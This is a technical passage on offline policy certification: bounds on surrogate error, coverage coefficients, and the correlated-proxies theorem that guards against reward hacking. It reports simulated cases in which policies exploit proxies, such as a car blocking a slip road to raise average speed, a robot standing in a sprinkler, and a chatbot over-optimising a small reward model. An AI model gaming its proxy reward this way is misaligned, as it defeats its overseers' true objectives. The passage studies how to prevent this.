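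Estimating Ben-David and colleagues' discrepancy with a classifier can also understate how far the policy has strayed from the data. Their formula uses the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves at telling source from target. Finding that classifier is usually intractable, so in practice they use an approximate one, and any classifier with a higher error makes the two distributions look more alike than they are. If the classifier does no better than chance, the policy may have stayed close to the data, or the classifier may just be poor.

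Scarce data cause a different failure even when the ratios are known. C(π) is the average of (π/μ)² under μ, and averaging the squared ratio over the records gives an estimate of it. For a policy that always chooses C, the squared ratio is 10,000 at C and zero elsewhere. A sample of 100 records has a 37 per cent chance of containing no C, and the estimate is then zero, although C(π) can never be less than 1. The estimate is therefore lowest when the data contain nothing relevant to the policy. Averaging the plain ratios over the records detects this case, because the average should be about 1 and here it is zero. Capping large ratios, a common way to stabilise such estimates, also makes the policy look closer to the data. With a cap of 20, the certificate for C would be 0.58.

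Other methods pick the ratio from a class of candidate functions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (Mao, 2023) compares several that use such a class to learn a policy. They assume that the class contains the true ratio for an optimal policy, or for a modified version of one. Some theories make the much stronger assumption that it contains the ratio for every candidate policy, which Mao regards as hard to satisfy in practice.

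A valid certificate needs an upper limit on the ratio, and therefore a lower limit on μ. If one of 100 records is a C, the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit on μ(C) is only about 0.0005. The ratio could then be nearly 2,000, which makes the certificate for C vacuous even if ε is known exactly. If 100 of 10,000 records are Cs, the lower limit rises to about 0.0084 and the certificate to about 0.13.

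## Bounding the surrogate's error from a finite dataset

So far we have assumed that ε, the surrogate's root mean squared error under μ, is known. In practice the analyst must estimate an upper bound on ε from n records, each consisting of an action a and a noisy result y. The bound is guaranteed only with some probability 1 − δ, because the dataset may be unrepresentative by chance. It also assumes that, for a given action a, y has mean J(a). If the records measure something other than the true objective, this cannot be detected from the formulas below.

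### Averages for each action

The simplest surrogate is the average of the recorded results for each action. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this average is likely to be from the true mean. Suppose an action has m independent results between 0 and 1, each with mean J. For a single result y and any positive η, the expected value of exp(η(y − J)) is at most exp(η²/8). Multiplying over the m results and applying Markov's inequality (a positive quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k) shows that the recorded average exceeds J by u or more with probability at most exp(mη²/8 − ηmu). This bound is smallest at η = 4u, where it equals exp(−2mu²). Setting it equal to δ gives a margin of u = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

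The three actions need six such margins, one in each direction for each action. By the union bound, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, so the analyst gives each a failure probability of δ/6. With δ = 0.05, the half-width for an action with m records is √(ln 120/(2m)). If 700 of 1,000 records are A, 290 are B and 10 are C, the half-width is 0.058 for A, 0.091 for B and 0.489 for C.

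The analyst can therefore learn very little about C from ten results, but they do help explain the surrogate value of 0.90. If C is truly worth 0.20, the chance that ten results average 0.90 or more is below 1 in 18,000. Luck could explain the overestimate with two or three results, but almost certainly not with ten, so the analyst would have to look for another cause, such as a functional form that forces a bad prediction at C.

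Bernstein's inequality gives a narrower interval when the results vary little. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the margin as v√(2 ln(1/δ)/m) + ln(1/δ)/(3m) for results between 0 and 1 with standard deviation v. If the analyst knew that v was 0.1 for C, the half-width would drop from 0.489 to 0.26.

The Hoeffding half-widths also bound ε². An action with share μ(a) contributes μ(a) × ln 120/(2,000 μ(a)) = 0.0024, whatever its share, because a smaller share reduces the action's weight by the same factor as it increases the squared half-width. The three contributions add up to 0.0072, so ε is at most 0.085. Using the coverage coefficient to get from ε back to C would give an allowance of 10 × 0.085 = 0.85, much worse than the 0.489 the analyst already had, so there is no reason to do this with only a handful of actions.

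### Choosing the surrogate from a finite class

With thousands of possible designs, most actions have no records, so the analyst has to infer their values from records of other actions. To do this, the analyst chooses the surrogate from a class F of functions, usually the one with the smallest mean squared error on the records. The standard guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the true objective J is in F. This holds automatically when the surrogate is a separate average for each of three actions, since F then contains every function on those actions, but a class of a million formulas satisfies it only if one of them equals J exactly.

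Suppose F is finite and all predictions and results lie between 0 and 1. Let ε²(f) be the mean squared error of f under μ, and for each record let

Z(f) = (f(a) − y)² − (J(a) − y)²,

which is how much worse f predicts that record than J does. Foster and Rakhlin's proof starts from two facts about Z(f). Its average is ε²(f), because expanding the squares leaves (f − J)² plus a cross term, 2(J − y)(f − J), that averages zero. Its variance is at most 4ε²(f), because Z(f) = (f − J)(f + J − 2y) and the second factor is never larger than 2 in size. Bernstein's inequality and a union bound over F then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

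ε²(f) ≤ (mean of Z(f) over the records) + √(8ε²(f)u/n) + 2u/(3n), where u = ln(|F|/δ).

The square root is at most ε²(f)/2 + 4u/n. The chosen surrogate fits the records at least as well as J does, since J was among the candidates, so its mean Z is zero or negative. Rearranging gives

ε² ≤ 28 ln(|F|/δ)/(3n).

For a million functions and δ = 0.05, the limit on ε is 0.40 with 1,000 records and 0.040 with 100,000. The size of the class matters much less than the number of records: going from a million functions to a trillion does not even double the limit on ε². Together with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this gives a complete certificate,

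J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − √(C(π) × 28 ln(|F|/δ)/(3n)).

With 100,000 records the allowance is 0.074 for a policy that always chooses B and 0.40 for one that always chooses C.

The limit on ε² shrinks as 1/n because the variance of Z(f) shrinks along with its mean. A cruder proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the squared losses and gives a limit of √(2 ln(2|F|/δ)/n). At 1,000 records the two limits are similar, 0.157 and 0.187, but at 100,000 they are 0.0016 and 0.019. The slower rate is the best possible for bounded losses in general, according to Foster and Rakhlin, and the faster one depends on the curvature of the squared loss. It also depends on realizability, without which picking the best-fitting member of a finite class can miss the 1/n rate. Other algorithms still attain that rate, but only for the gap between their error and that of the best function in F, whose own error must then be added.

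If the bound on ε² shrinks as 1/n, the allowance shrinks only as 1/√n, because it contains ε rather than ε². Halving the allowance therefore takes four times as much data, or sixteen times as much if the bound on ε² shrinks at the slower rate of 1/√n.

### Linear surrogates

Linear surrogates form an infinite class, but they have a more detailed guarantee, with a separate width for each action. Suppose J(a) = θ·φ(a), where φ(a) lists the features of action a and θ is an unknown vector of weights. This is again realizability. The analyst fits the weights by ridge regression with penalty λ. Let V be λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records. Substituting "truth plus noise" for each result in the ridge formula gives

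Ĵ(a) − J(a) = φ(a)ᵀV⁻¹[Σ φ(aᵢ)(yᵢ − J(aᵢ))] − λφ(a)ᵀV⁻¹θ.

The opening term comes from noise and the other from shrinking the weights towards zero. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to separate the action from everything else, and prove a limit on the noise that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The result is

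|Ĵ(a) − J(a)| ≤ √(φ(a)ᵀV⁻¹φ(a)) × [σ√(2 ln(√(det V/det λI)/δ)) + √λ S].

Here σ is the scale of the noise, which can be set to 1/2 when results lie between 0 and 1. The analyst must supply S, an upper limit on the length of θ. The square of the factor in front is roughly the feature coverage of the action divided by n. Since the bracket does not depend on the action, the inequality holds for all actions at once, including those absent from the records.

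Suppose 500 patients took drug P alone and 500 took drug Q alone, the true effects add up, and each is between 0 and 0.5. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a half-width of 0.18 for the combination, although no patient took both. The formula is a poor choice when actions share no features. For A, B and C, with S = √3, it gives half-widths of 0.15, 0.23 and 1.21, more than twice the Hoeffding half-widths.

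This bound also holds when the choice of each recorded action depends on earlier results. A recommender that shows an item more often after good responses produces such records. The Hoeffding half-widths above do not cover them, because the number of records for an item is then partly random. For separate averages, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive intervals that remain valid in this case. With noise of scale 1/2, their half-widths for the three actions are 0.075, 0.113 and 0.564, so covering this case widens the intervals only modestly.

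The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning large deviations are no more common than under a normal distribution of scale σ. Noise in bounded outcomes always satisfies this, but noise in incomes or waiting times may not. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends these confidence regions to other kinds of noise. It also notes that the textbook region, which uses a chi-squared quantile, can fail at finite sample sizes when the normal model's assumptions do not hold.

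A weaker guarantee still holds if J is not linear. *Robust linear least squares regression* (2010) studies bounds of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n on how much worse a fitted function with d features predicts than the best linear one. These bounds do not limit the systematic error, which is the distance between the best linear function and J.

### Choosing and certifying on the same records

Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse also applies to lower bounds. Suppose there are 10,000 actions, all worth exactly 0.50, and each has 100 records with results of 0 or 1. For an action chosen before seeing the data, the recorded average minus 0.122 is a valid lower bound with 95 per cent confidence. But the highest of the 10,000 averages will be about 0.69, and subtracting 0.122 from it gives a lower bound of about 0.57, which is above the action's true value of 0.50.

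The usual remedy is a uniform convergence bound, which holds for every candidate at once. The union bound is the easiest way to get one. In the example, it raises the margin from 0.122 to 0.247, which gives a valid certificate of about 0.45. The margin only roughly doubles for ten thousand candidates because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

The surrogate depends on the records, so the union bound has to be taken over F to give a limit on ε² that holds for every surrogate in F, as the one above does. The policies need no further correction because the Cauchy-Schwarz step is algebraic and holds for every policy, however long the search that found it. But if the analyst also estimates C(π) from the records, that estimate must be valid for every policy the search could have returned.

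For an infinite class F, ln|F| is infinite and the union bound fails. The analyst instead uses a covering number, which is the number of functions needed for every member of F to lie within a distance r of one of them. They then apply the union bound to these functions and add an allowance for the distance r. *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* (2013) proves a bound of this kind, with the logarithm of the covering number divided by n, plus a term for how much functions near the same covering function can differ. For linear functions whose vector of d weights has length at most 1, the logarithm is at most d ln(1 + 2/r). With ten weights and r = 0.01, this limit is 53, whereas ln|F| is 14 for a class of a million functions.

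Richer classes need far more data. For Lipschitz functions of k variables, the logarithm of the covering number grows like r⁻ᵏ. Balancing r² against r⁻ᵏ/n gives a squared error that shrinks only as n^(−2/(k+2)). With ten variables, halving ε² takes 64 times as many records.

With sample splitting, the analyst chooses a candidate using half the records and certifies it using the other half. The choice doesn't depend on the second half, so no union bound is needed. The margin is √2 times as large as for a single candidate tested on all the records, but at 95 per cent confidence it is smaller than the union bound's margin when there are more than 20 candidates. In the example, splitting reduces the winner's margin from 0.247 to 0.173.

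A smaller margin does not always give a higher certificate. When all 10,000 actions are worth 0.50, the winner's average falls back to about 0.50 on the fresh half, and splitting gives a certificate of 0.33, compared with 0.45 from the union bound. Splitting does better when the winner really is good. If one action is worth 0.90, splitting gives about 0.73 and the union bound about 0.65.

Splitting the data can help more when decisions span many steps. The analyst fits each step's value function using the one already fitted for the next step, so without splitting, both fits use the same data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) compares the two remedies for linear surrogates with d features and H steps. Covering every value function that the next step might produce requires a width of order dH, and splitting the data reduces this to order √d × H. With 100 features, the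 width shrinks by a factor of ten, though each step then has only a fraction of the data.

Even with data splitting, the analyst can use fresh records from μ to certify a candidate policy directly only if the policy behaves as μ does. Otherwise, the analyst must apply importance weights to the records or return to a bound that uses ε and C(π).

### How the training loss changes the guarantee

Minimising the squared error is the usual choice, but it penalises a prediction of 0.05 for a true mean of 0.01 exactly as much as a prediction of 0.54 for a true mean of 0.50. When results are 0 or 1, the first pair of values is much easier to tell apart from data, because results vary less when their mean is near 0 or 1. The binary cross-entropy loss, −y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f), accounts for this by penalising the error near zero nearly eight times as heavily, on average, as the one near the middle.

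Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this means for decisions. In their simplest setting, the analyst observes a context, such as a patient's history, and chooses one of K actions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The training data give the cost of every action in every context, so coverage is perfect. The chosen policy takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. Let q = K ln(K|F|/δ)/n. Under realizability, and up to constant factors, the regret against the best policy is at most

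- √q with the squared loss,
- √(V*q) + q with cross-entropy, where V* is the average cost of the best policy.

When the best policy's cost is close to zero, the second bound shrinks as 1/n. With three actions, a million functions, 100,000 records and V* = 0.01, the two bounds are 0.023 and 0.003, before constant factors. Wang and colleagues credit the cross-entropy result to Foster and Krishnamurthy, and include impossibility results showing that the squared loss cannot adapt to small costs in this way.

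A third loss improves the bound further by training the surrogate to predict the whole distribution of costs rather than the mean, maximising the likelihood of the recorded costs. The variances of the costs under the chosen and best policies then replace the factor V* in the bound, so the regret shrinks as 1/n whenever those costs are nearly predictable, even if they are high. This follows from a general inequality for distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The means of two such distributions differ by at most 6σh + 8h², where σ is the standard deviation of one distribution and h is the Hellinger distance between them, which maximum likelihood controls. As σ goes to zero, only the h² term remains. This approach requires a stronger form of realizability, because the class must contain the true distribution of costs for every context and action. A class of distributions may also have to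 be larger than a class of means.

In the worst case, all three losses have the same 1/√n rate. Wang and colleagues report that the same pattern holds in offline reinforcement learning, but a better loss improves the fit only where there are data.

The other choice is whether to fit absolute or relative values. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, suppose that the records contain several actions a for each context x, each with a numerical reward. A pointwise loss fits the rewards, while a pairwise loss fits the differences between rewards in the same context. Their assumption, weak realizability, is that the true reward equals f(x, a) + b(x), where f belongs to the class and b is any function of the context. If the rewards are ratings of written answers, b could be how generous the raters are towards a particular question. It does not affect which answer is best, and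 it cancels in every difference between rewards for the same question.

For a finite class, the pointwise bound contains an error term that does not shrink as the dataset grows, because the class may be unable to represent b. The pairwise bound has no such term. Both bounds also contain a term that grows with the size of the rewards. This term shrinks with the number of contexts under the pointwise loss, but with the total number of records under the pairwise loss. Lee and colleagues also construct a problem in which pointwise fitting yields a suboptimal policy with high probability, while the probability that pairwise fitting finds the best policy approaches one exponentially fast as contexts are added.

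For linear surrogates, either pointwise or pairwise fitting can give lower regret. If the records seldom contain both a good and a bad action for the same context, reward differences carry little information and absolute rewards carry more. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation with no nuisance term b, and pointwise fitting had the lower regret in all eight repetitions at every positive rate of informative pairs they tried. As they increased b, pairwise fitting came to have the lower regret. They also trained linear surrogates to select among stored answers from a small language model, using the scores of three existing reward models as the truth. With at least 64 scored answers per question, pairwise fitting had significantly lower regret for all three. With 512, the reduction was between 10 and 24 per cent. Because the labels were reward-model scores, these figures do not show how the two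 losses compare on human judgements. When the labels are human choices between answers, training uses a preference likelihood, which Lee and colleagues leave for future work.

A pairwise surrogate has no absolute level, so a certificate cannot start from its raw value. The analyst can instead start from the average recorded reward, which estimates J(μ) directly, add the predicted gain over μ in the same contexts, and subtract allowances for the error in both estimates.

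### Estimating the error from held-out labels

All of these limits on ε assume realizability or something close to it. An analyst who doubts that assumption can instead set aside some records from μ, compare the surrogate with the true value on each, and average the squared differences to estimate ε². This works for any surrogate, including a neural network for which ln|F| is very large.

Suppose the analyst obtains the exact true value for 100 actions drawn from μ. As before, the sample has a 37 per cent chance of not containing C. If it doesn't, every squared error in the sample is 0.0001, so the estimate of ε² is also 0.0001, although the correct figure is 0.005. Multiplying the estimated ε of 0.01 by √100 gives an allowance of 0.10, and the analyst certifies a value of 0.80 for C, four times its true value.

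A safe estimate has to allow for errors the sample could have missed. If actions with a total probability of p under μ have an error of 1 and all others have none, a sample of m labels will include none of the actions with errors with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. That probability stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 3/m. So even if the surrogate matches every label, the 95 per cent upper limit on ε² is about 3/m, and the allowance for a policy is about √(3C(π)/m). The table gives this best case.

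| Held-out labels | Allowance for B | Allowance for C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The analyst needs at least 3C(π)/b² labels to reduce the allowance to b. For b = 0.1, that is about 1,000 for B and 30,000 for C. This number is proportional to the coverage coefficient, so a policy that moves away from the data makes the surrogate less reliable and also increases the number of labels needed to check it.

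The surrogate in the example is imperfect, and checking it takes even more labels. A certificate for C exceeds zero only if the upper limit on ε², whose true value is 0.005, is below 0.0081. Getting the limit that low takes about 156,000 labels with Hoeffding's inequality. Bernstein's inequality needs only about 5,700, because squared errors between 0 and 1 have a variance no larger than their mean, which is small here. About 57 of those 5,700 labels would be for Cs. An analyst who can choose what to label would do far better to label a few Cs directly, since one exact value is enough to reveal the error of 0.70.

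Real labels are usually noisy, and the variance of the noise adds to the estimate. If the results for A, B and C are all 0 or 1, the average squared difference between surrogate and result is 0.251, of which 0.246 is noise. Once the analyst adds the sampling margin, 0.251 is still a valid upper limit on ε², but it is fifty times too high. Two independent results for the same action, y and y′, remove the noise term, because the product (Ĵ − y)(Ĵ − y′) equals (Ĵ − J)² on average. The analyst cannot separate noise from surrogate error this way when each action has only one result, as in most medical records.

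Reusing held-out labels also weakens the bound. An analyst who compares 20 surrogates on the same labels and keeps the best one has to apply the union bound again, which raises the best-case limit from 3/m to 6/m. The count must include every surrogate the analyst discarded.

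## Errors that more data of the same kind does not remove

Ten recorded results for C average 0.90, and the Hoeffding half-width for ten results is 0.489. An analyst who allows for sampling error but not systematic error therefore certifies a value of at least 0.411 for C, although its true value is 0.20. If further results keep averaging 0.90, the overstatement grows, with the certified value rising to 0.745 at 100 results, 0.851 at 1,000 and 0.885 at 10,000.

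### Where systematic error comes from

The function class F may not contain the true function, as with the straight line fitted to the dose curve. The joint error λ in the domain-adaptation bound accounts for the same problem.

The labels may measure something other than the goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated motorway where a few automated cars drive among human ones. The true objective is to keep the average journey time short, and the surrogate is average speed. In ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. But a policy trained to maximise average speed stops an automated car on the slip road. The cars behind it never finish their journeys, but average speed rises because the motorway traffic flows freely.

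The records may also be selective. Suppose C succeeds in 36 of 180 trials, a rate of 0.20. If every success enters the records but only 4 of the 144 failures do, the recorded rate is 36/40 = 0.90. Doctors who give a treatment mainly to patients who would have recovered anyway produce a similar error, even if they record every case.

Of these problems, only a poor choice of F can be detected from the records. If the fitted function predicts 0.90 for C but fresh results average 0.20, the analyst can see the mismatch and pick a richer class, though this increases statistical error. If the labels or the recording are wrong, the fresh results also average 0.90, so the analyst sees no mismatch.

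### How far the error can grow

Let b be the root mean square of the systematic error under μ,

b² = Σ μ(a) [J̄(a) − J(a)]²,

where J̄(a) is again the value that the fit would reach with unlimited data. Let s be the same quantity for the statistical error. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to each part separately gives

Ĵ(π) − J(π) ≤ √C(π) × s + √C(π) × b.

More records shrink the statistical error s but not the systematic error b. If all the error in the three-action example is systematic, b is 0.071, and the allowance for C is at least 0.707 however many records there are. Once s is well below b, the analyst can improve the certificate only by reducing b or by choosing a policy closer to the data.

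Errors can come close to this limit. One example is a policy that spreads its doses evenly over the last hundredth of the range, where the true dose curve drops to zero. Its coverage coefficient is 100 and b is about 5.8 per cent of the peak value, so the error bound is 58 per cent of the peak. The straight line overestimates this policy's value by about 49 per cent of the peak.

### The correlated-proxies theorem

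A bound in terms of b needs the surrogate and the true objective to be on the same scale. Average speed and journey time, for example, are on different scales, so their mean squared difference is meaningless. Laidlaw and colleagues use correlation instead. They require the surrogate, which they call a proxy, to have a positive correlation r with the true objective under μ. They call the policy that produced the data the base policy.

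Write J(μ) and Ĵ(μ) for the true and surrogate values of the base policy, and σ_J and σ_Ĵ for the standard deviations of the two values across the actions in the data. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of π from μ, which is C(π) − 1. Then for every policy π that takes no action absent from μ,

[J(π) − J(μ)]/σ_J ≥ (1/r) × ( [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)]/σ_Ĵ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

The left-hand side is the true improvement over the base policy, and the right-hand side is the improvement in the surrogate minus a penalty for leaving the region the data cover. Both improvements are in standard deviations.

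The proof begins by standardising both values. Let z(a) = [J(a) − J(μ)]/σ_J, and let ẑ(a) be the same expression for the surrogate. Under μ, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their average product is r. The difference ẑ − rz therefore has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Because its mean under μ is zero, its average under π is

Σ [π(a) − μ(a)] [ẑ(a) − r z(a)] = Σ {[π(a) − μ(a)]/√μ(a)} × {√μ(a) [ẑ(a) − r z(a)]},

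and Cauchy-Schwarz limits this to √χ² × √(1 − r²). Rearranging and dividing by r gives the theorem.

The theorem places no limit on how wrong the surrogate is at any single action, as long as the correlation under μ is r. It also makes no assumption about the cause of the error, so r reflects both noise in the fit and systematic error.

In the three-action example, J(μ) is 0.526, Ĵ(μ) is 0.537, σ_J is 0.056, σ_Ĵ is 0.051 and r is only about 0.155, because the error at C almost cancels the agreement on A and B. For a policy that always chooses B, the surrogate improves by 1.03 standard deviations and the penalty is 1.55. The bound is therefore (1.03 − 1.55)/0.155, or −3.33 standard deviations, which gives a certificate of about 0.34, compared with 0.459 for the certificate that used ε. The true improvement of B over the data is 1.32 standard deviations, but the theorem does not guarantee any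 improvement.

To turn the bound into a certificate, the analyst needs J(μ) and σ_J, which are unknown if the labels measure the wrong thing. The only unknown in showing that π beats the base policy is r, because the right-hand side is positive whenever the squared improvement in the surrogate, measured in standard deviations, exceeds (1 − r²)χ². For B, the correlation r would have to be above 0.75.

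Even at a correlation of 0.155, some policies have a certificate above the data's value. One that chooses B 86 per cent of the time and C otherwise has a certificate of 0.534, slightly better than the data's 0.526, and a true value of 0.544. It changes the probability of each action almost exactly in proportion to the surrogate's standardised value, which gives the largest surrogate improvement for a given divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues show that no certified improvement can exceed (1 − √(1 − r²))/r × √χ² standard deviations, where r is the correlation and χ² is the divergence. The factor multiplying √χ² is 0.08 for a correlation of 0.155, 0.27 for 0.5 and 0.63 for 0.9.

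Dropping the constants leaves an objective that an analyst can optimise:

maximise Ĵ(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_Ĵ √(1 − r²).

The bound is zero for the base policy, so a policy that truly maximises the bound cannot be worse than the base policy, but it may be no better. For every r strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some covered policy improves both the true objective and the surrogate, yet no policy has a positive bound. For every such r, they also construct a problem in which the bound can be positive and maximising it gives the best policy under the true objective. Which of these a real problem resembles depends on the details of the surrogate and the data, and Laidlaw and colleagues give no general test for this.

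### Five simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on the motorway task and four others. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the surrogate omits the political damage they cause. In the glucose task, the policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and the surrogate prioritises low insulin costs over the patient's health. The chatbot task trains a small language model against a reward model with 70 million parameters, while one with 8 billion parameters serves as the true reward. In the tomato task, a robot is meant to water plants in a simple grid world, but the surrogate also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which every plant looks watered.

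Four of the five tasks involve many decisions in a row, so there are two ways to measure the distance from the base policy. One compares the probabilities that the policies give each action in a given situation. The other compares occupancy measures, the shares of time that each policy spends in each situation, or on each pair of situation and action. The theorem concerns occupancy. The table gives the median true value over five training runs, and higher is always better.

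| Training | Motorway (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Surrogate, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on situations | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
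| Chi-squared on situations | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True objective | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In every task, training on the surrogate alone produced a policy far worse than the base policy, even though the surrogate and the true objective were positively correlated under the base policy. The occupancy penalties prevented this. In the motorway and glucose tasks, the best of them achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true objective, but in the pandemic task the best achieved only about 21 per cent. Penalties on action probabilities gave no clear improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. The evidence that chi-squared penalties work better than KL penalties is more mixed.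 A KL penalty on situations had the highest median in the pandemic task, but its results in the motorway task varied enormously between runs.

These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method its best result on the true objective, which an analyst without access to that objective could not identify. The implementation also weakens the link with the theorem. It estimates the density ratio with a discriminator, limits the size of the resulting penalty in training and discards the most extreme 1 per cent at each end when estimating χ². This trimming, like capping large ratios, understates the distance from the data. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the penalty helps, but they do not provide performance guarantees for the resulting policies.

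### Why limiting changes in action probabilities is not enough

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no tuning of the action-probability penalties prevents these failures in every problem. For any such penalty, there is a problem in which some policy improves the penalised surrogate but is worse than the base policy on the true objective. This holds for any correlation r strictly between 0 and 1, any measure of distance between action probabilities from a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function used to scale that distance.

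The construction relies on a small change repeated many times. In one situation the agent can stay or leave for good. Staying is better, but the surrogate scores leaving higher. The surrogate agrees with the truth in two further situations, which brings the overall correlation up to r. Suppose the base policy leaves with a probability of 1 per cent at each step and the new policy with 2 per cent. The KL divergence between these action probabilities is only 0.004, so a penalty on it is tiny. But over a long run the new policy spends far less of its time in the good situation. With a discount factor of 0.99 and r = 0.5, the true value falls by 0.083 standard deviations and the surrogate rises by the same amount. An occupancy penalty would reflect the extra time in the bad situation.

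The two kinds of penalty are identical in a problem with a single decision, so this impossibility result does not apply to such problems. Laidlaw and colleagues treat a chatbot's answer to a prompt as a single decision, which is why the chatbot column has no separate occupancy results.

### The worst case over every correlated objective

The theorem's bound is valid but not the best possible, because the proof does not use everything that the analyst knows about the surrogate. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true objective that has correlation r with the surrogate and a given mean and variance under μ. They find the one that is worst for π and derive its value in closed form. Let g be the surrogate's improvement in standard deviations, [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)]/σ_Ĵ. The result is

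[J(π) − J(μ)]/σ_J ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Subtracting g² from χ² removes the part of the divergence that the surrogate's own improvement accounts for. The certificate for B rises from 0.34 to 0.47, slightly above the 0.459 obtained using ε.

With only three actions, exactly two true objectives fit the constraints. The real one gives A, B and C values of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20, and the other gives them about 0.54, 0.47 and 0.97. Both have the same mean, variance and correlation with the surrogate, but C is the worst action under the real objective and the best under the other. The formula takes the lower of each policy's two values as its certificate, which gives 0.50 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.20 for C. A mixed policy can have a higher certificate than any of these, because its worst case must come from a single objective. The mixture of 86 per cent B and 14 per cent C now has a certificate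 of 0.540 instead of 0.534.

The new bound and the older one certify the same policies as improvements on the data. Squaring both sides shows that the new bound is positive exactly when g is positive and g² exceeds (1 − r²)χ², which is also the condition for the older bound. The new bound gives a more accurate size for the improvement and is a better target for training.

Liu and colleagues trained policies on this target and compared them with retrained versions of the earlier chi-squared method. The worst-case columns below are in standard deviations of the true objective, with the base policy at zero.

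| Task | Base policy, true value | Chi-squared penalty, true value | Max-min, true value | Chi-squared penalty, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
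| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The max-min policies have better worst cases in all five tasks but lower true values in three. Both results are possible because the true objective may be far from the worst one that the correlation allows.

Every worst case in the table is negative, so none of these policies has a certified improvement over the base policy, although nine of the ten did improve on it. Keeping the base policy would have scored zero on the target that the max-min method tries to maximise, so training fell well short of the optimum. The two bounds are positive for the same policies, so the original theorem would not have certified them either. The very large figures for the pandemic also suggest that estimated density ratios are too unstable here for a usable certificate.

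Some policies also visited combinations of situation and action that never occurred in the base policy's runs. The theorem doesn't apply to these combinations, and Liu and colleagues leave them out of the worst-case figures. On the motorway, the chi-squared policy spent about 0.04 per cent of its time in such combinations. Training the discriminator more thoroughly roughly halved that share. The max-min policy visited none.

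A narrower set of possible objectives can make the bound positive. In a second method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true objective is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. With the surrogate's features, the worst case for the resulting policy is +0.20 standard deviations on the motorway and +0.65 in the pandemic. Those features leave out part of the true objective, including journey time on the motorway and political cost in the pandemic. With the true objective's features, the worst cases drop to −0.12 and −0.17, so the certified improvement depended on the incomplete feature list.

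### How anyone could know the correlation

The surrogate, the true objective and the data determine the correlation r, so an analyst cannot choose it freely. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one whose policy did best on the true objective. Liu and colleagues tried values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case performance. The second procedure does not need the true objective, but it provides no evidence that the selected r is correct. They acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to choose r when it is unknown.

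A prediction error that is small relative to σ_J² implies a high correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that r is at least 1 − κ if ε² is at most κσ_J². When κ is below 1, a slightly stronger bound, √(1 − κ), holds because a surrogate with correlation r has a mean squared error of at least (1 − r²)σ_J² even after the best possible shift and rescaling. Neither bound is useful in the three-action example, where ε² is 1.6 times σ_J². A surrogate can have a small error simply because the actions in the data are all about equally good, and it may then be nearly useless for telling them apart.

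Held-out click data can also establish only that the surrogate correlates with clicks. If the goal is satisfaction, a correlation between clicks and satisfaction needs separate evidence.

Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true value for a sample of the data, calculating its correlation with the surrogate's value, and using the lower end of a confidence interval from Fisher's transformation. This works reasonably well when both values are roughly normally distributed, but it can fail badly when the surrogate's errors are rare. A sample of 100 actions has a 37 per cent chance of containing no C. Such a sample almost certainly contains both A and B, which give only two distinct points. The surrogate ranks B above A, as the truth does, so the sample correlation is exactly 1. Fisher's interval shrinks to the single value 1, the penalty disappears and the analyst chooses C.

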